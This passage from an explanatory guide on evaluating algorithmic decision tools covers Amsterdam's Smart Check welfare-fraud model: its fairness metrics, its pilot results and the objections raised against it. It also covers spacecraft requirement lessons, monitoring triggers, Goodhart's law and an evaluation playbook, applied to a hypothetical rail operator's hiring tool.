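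A veto lets a group block an option without having to put a number on its objection. It is useful when harms are severe or hard to reverse, and for people who can't otherwise make themselves heard. A related method, Value Dams and Flows, discards features that even a small share of people strongly oppose and favours those that many people like. Herrmann and colleagues object that it aggregates answers without considering differences in power. If blocking a feature takes objections from 5% of respondents, foreign-trained applicants could be too few to stop one that harms only them, while a slightly larger group of managers could stop one that merely annoys them.

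Vetoes are often criticised for causing deadlock, and in this example three groups with unrestricted vetoes could easily block A, B and C. The operator can limit each veto to harms that everyone named in advance. Applicants might be able to block automatic rejection, for instance, but not the colour of the form. The operator should also score its existing hiring process alongside the new configurations, because that process stays in place if every proposal is blocked. If recruiters without the tool read only the first 40 applications to arrive, vetoing the tool protects the people who applied early.

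## What pilots and use reveal that earlier metrics missed

In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients in Amsterdam asked the city to stop work on Smart Check, an AI model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The council had no veto, and the city carried on. It measured and corrected the model's bias and tried the model on real applications in 2023, then dropped it because of the results. Amsterdam disclosed enough about the project for outsiders to compare the metric results with the council's objections.

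### How the city built Smart Check

MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project together. Their main article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the calculations.

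When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity.

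The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. After hearing the council's comments, the city used fewer variables and removed age. The council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

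### The fairness measure and the first results

The developers had to decide what counts as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of the model. Here, a "wrongly flagged" application is one that did not need investigating.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
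| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

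That is a reasonable choice, but equalising the false positive share would not equalise the chance that an applicant with nothing to investigate is flagged. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant in this group would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The fairness identity in the previous section implies that the city could not expect to equalise every measure.

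The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of people with Western ones. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which gave it a baseline for the model.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. The developers did not try to correct other biases. The gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone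 else.

### What happened in the pilot

The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, so the city went ahead with a pilot in mid-2023. The model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
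| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly traces the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. To use invented figures, suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigating and 25% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, the model makes 350 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 49 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones. The city had in effect made a domain assumption that new applicants would resemble people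 it had already investigated. Raising the cut-off could have produced fewer flags.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Part of it may come from how people judged whether a flag was correct, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22% (the other figures are invented). The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero.

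Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. That was enough to justify stopping if approval required evidence that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others wanted about another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

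### What the objectors had asked

The pilot tested whether the model treated groups equally and whether it found problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers. Both criteria were sensible, and the city deserves credit for acting on the results, but most of the objections were about other issues.

| Objection | Who made it | What evidence would bear on it | Did the two criteria cover it? |
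|---|---|---|---|
| Screening everyone is disproportionate when about 3% commit fraud | Participation Council | Investigations per error found, followed by a judgement about what is acceptable | Partly |
| Is it to my advantage or disadvantage? | Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council | Late payments caused and debts prevented | No |
| Officials will hide behind the system | Henk Kroon, a welfare advocate | How often and how quickly officials correct mistakes | No |
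| Migrant women may fare worse even if migrants as a whole do not | Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city | Wrongful flags for combinations of characteristics | Only if the city tested combinations |
| Nobody should predict citizens' behaviour from past data | De Zwart | None, because it is an objection of principle | No |

A better pilot could have covered the second and third objections. The city had projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, and it could have checked this by following applicants for a year. It could also have tested combinations of characteristics, although with 1,600 applications, many of these groups would have been too small for reliable results.

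No pilot could have settled the last objection, because even a perfectly accurate and unbiased model would profile people, and the council could still have opposed it. This was what the previous section calls a conflict over values, but the city treated it mainly as a question of fact. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, similarly asked what kind of profiling is justified and said this was something "you cannot put into a checkbox". The city had told elected members about the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development.

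Safeguards may not change such views either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

### The city's side

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Its existing process also harmed people. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only those who really needed it. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal like the one in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. A city spokesperson added that national law obliges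 municipalities to punish people and creates distrust.

Stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet replied that the council had always considered that process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. A fair comparison would hold the caseworkers to the same limits as the model.

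The city's public records of the project are incomplete. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes the Participation Council's "valuable input" without mentioning that the council asked the city to stop. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model judges applications better than staff. Another city reading these pages could conclude that participation went well and the model worked. Bodaar was more candid, answering "Niente, zero, nada" when asked about using AI to evaluate applicants again.

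### Missing requirements and confused users

An unexpected result in a pilot can mean that nobody stated a requirement, that the system failed to meet one, or that people misunderstood what the system was supposed to do. Lutz and Mikulski studied how to tell these apart in spacecraft. They analysed 463 reports of unexpected behaviour during testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight.

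In testing, engineers resolved 218 of the problems by changing the flight software, and 46 of those changes (21%) implemented a requirement that had been missing or incomplete. In flight, 11 of 44 software changes (25%) did the same. Four of the 11 made up for failing hardware, such as a damaged solar array. The other seven dealt with unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and kept it from working out its position. Testing had mostly revealed subtle dependencies between components. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the flight data include only critical problems, but some requirements were still missing after launch.

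In other cases the software worked correctly but surprised people. One tester thought that a data channel showed a counter's current value, but it showed the highest value so far. Another expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, mention an instrument for which "deploy" meant closing the cover. Projects often close reports of such surprises without changing anything. In 26 of the test reports that led to no change, Lutz and Mikulski thought the same confusion could recur in flight, where acting on it might be dangerous. They recommend treating these false alarms, along with near misses, as warnings.

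The rail operator could have both kinds of report. The case of the foreign-trained controller, whom a colleague happened to recognise, was a near miss that revealed a missing requirement. A recruiter might also complain that the tool ranked an excellent applicant last, when the applicant in fact lacked a compulsory certificate. The vendor might close the complaint because the ranking was correct. But a recruiter who can't see the reason may override the next correct ranking, so the screen should show which certificate is missing.

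The Smart Check pilot had both a missing requirement and an unmet one. The missing one concerned applicants with children. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot wrongly flagged them more often, and the city said its bias analysis had not covered whether people had children. The city did have a requirement for nationality, but the model failed to meet it. Interviews with parents might have prevented the first problem, but interviews would not have fixed the model's failure on nationality.

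Lutz and Mikulski also advise engineers to change the software rather than the operating procedure if a mistake could have severe effects. The rail operator might tell recruiters to watch for foreign employers, but a recruiter with 34 seconds per application will forget. They suggest sharing lessons across similar systems too, which a vendor with many customers could easily do. Lutz and Mikulski drew their recommendations from one laboratory's spacecraft and were only starting to apply them to new projects, so it is unknown how many problems the recommendations prevent.

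### Keeping the criteria up to date

Lutz and Mikulski want engineers to keep the reason for every requirement and to trace each requirement to the software or procedure that satisfies it. An evaluator can do the same for metrics. The entries below are invented.

| Concern, in someone's words | Metric | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| "People will stop thinking" | Extra mistakes per 100 bad rankings, with the tool compared to without | A new model, or less time per application |
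| "It didn't know my railway" | Summaries, out of 300, that omit foreign experience | A complaint about a type of employer missing from the test |
| "We'll get the blame" | Share of bad shortlists for which managers question only the recruiter | A new manager or disciplinary rule |
| "Nobody told me why" | None yet | The next review |

Where the table lists a concern without a metric, as in its last row, the operator should admit the gap. The operator can drop any metric that isn't tied to a concern, unless someone can explain its purpose. Each row also needs a date and the version of the tool. When journalists asked, Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, including the split between training and test data.

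Complaints and overrides should go into one log, with the tool's output, what the recruiter did, the reason and what happened later. The log will contain little about people who never learn that they have a reason to complain. The operator can make up for this by having the expert panel read 20 randomly chosen rejected applications from each batch. If 5% of the rejected applicants are capable, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and the samples from three batches together have a 95% chance.

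The operator should also decide in advance what would prompt the evaluator to interview people again. Such triggers fit naturally into continuous monitoring, the final stage of CIRCLE. Suppose the operator normally receives four complaints a month and sets the trigger at nine. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone will set it off about once every four years. If the underlying rate doubles to eight, the chance of reaching the trigger in any given month is 41%, so the operator would typically notice within two or three months. A trigger of six would detect the change sooner but would cause a false alarm about every five months.

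Some triggers shouldn't be numerical. One complaint about a harm that isn't on anyone's list should be enough to reopen the list, however many recruiters are satisfied. A change in who applies should also reopen it, for instance if a foreign railway closes and many of its controllers look for work. A scheduled review, such as once a year, is also useful because people can get used to a problem and stop reporting it.

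### Better scores without less harm

Once a metric affects someone's contract or bonus, they have a reason to improve the number by whatever means is easiest. A measure tends to become less informative when people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. This can happen even when people are honest. Amsterdam's developers openly worked to equalise one measure between nationalities, and the gap affecting parents widened as a side effect.

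At the rail operator, several people could improve a score while capable applicants went on losing interviews:

- The vendor could train the tool on the applications that the operator uses for testing.
- Recruiters could click through every file without reading it.
- A manager could narrow the definition of "capable", so that fewer rejections count as mistakes.
- The vendor could make the chatbot list every employer in a summary too long for anyone to read.

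The usual defence is to add a second measurement that the same trick wouldn't improve. The operator can keep some test cases secret from the vendor and replace them regularly. Suppose the chatbot omitted foreign experience in 36 of 300 summaries last year. This year it does so in nine of the same 300, but in 33 of 300 new ones (invented figures). This would suggest that the vendor fixed the cases it had seen but hardly improved the chatbot on others. For recruiters, the operator could record how long files stay open and occasionally plant an application with an obvious strength near the bottom of the list. The expert panel, not the manager, should approve any change to the definition of "capable", and the operator should recalculate earlier results under the new definition.

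Recruiters who know that the operator times them may leave files open while they get coffee, and may stop admitting mistakes in confidential interviews. They have much less reason to cheat if the operator uses the figures to decide how much time recruiters need rather than to rank them. A vendor still has a reason to cheat because it is paid for the result, so the contract should let the operator test new versions on cases the vendor has never seen.

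### Connecting the model to outcomes

Even secret test cases measure only a step towards what people care about. Evaluators in international development have tried to connect such steps to the eventual result. In December 2025, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, worked with the Agency Fund and IDinsight to publish a playbook for evaluating generative AI. Organisations that used the playbook wanted to see how others applied it. The think tank's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces the resulting case studies.

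*About this playbook* divides evaluation into four levels. The last column suggests measures for the rail operator.

| Level | What evaluators ask | At the rail operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | How often its rankings agree with the expert panel |
| Product | Do people use the product and keep using it? | Share of batches for which recruiters use it |
| User | Does it change what people know, feel and do? | Extra mistakes recruiters make when a ranking is wrong |
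| Impact | Do people with access to it end up better off? | Share of new controllers who qualify, and capable applicants rejected |

The playbook treats the levels as a logical progression, since people will probably abandon a tool that doesn't work, and a tool nobody uses can't improve anyone's life. After a poor result at one level, evaluators may return to an earlier one. Ohlenburg and Gandhi apply this to FarmerChat, a chatbot for farmers from the organisation Digital Green. They plan to use the results of randomised trials in the next round of evaluation. If the trials show no benefit, they will ask at which level the expected chain of effects broke down.

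The progression suits a chatbot, which farmers can ignore, better than it suits hiring or welfare. Applicants can't opt out of a ranking, and recruiters may keep using a poor tool because it saves them time. High use could even be a sign of over-reliance, so the operator shouldn't count it as a success by itself. Most of the people the tool affects also don't use it, and the playbook's question about impact is worded in terms of people with access to the product. The operator needs to extend that question to applicants.

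The levels still help find the cause of a disappointing result. If the first three levels look fine but fewer new controllers qualify than before, the problem may be what the panel counts as a good applicant, as in the earlier example of disruption management, and better training for recruiters wouldn't fix that.

The operator could run its own trial by introducing the tool in ten of its 20 regions, chosen at random, and comparing the share of new controllers who qualify there with the share in the other ten. Suppose this share normally varies between regions with a standard deviation of eight percentage points (an invented figure). The tool would then have to change the share by about 11 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The trial could easily miss a smaller loss. It also covers only people the operator hired, so the operator would need the panel's samples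 of rejected applications to find out who it should have hired instead.
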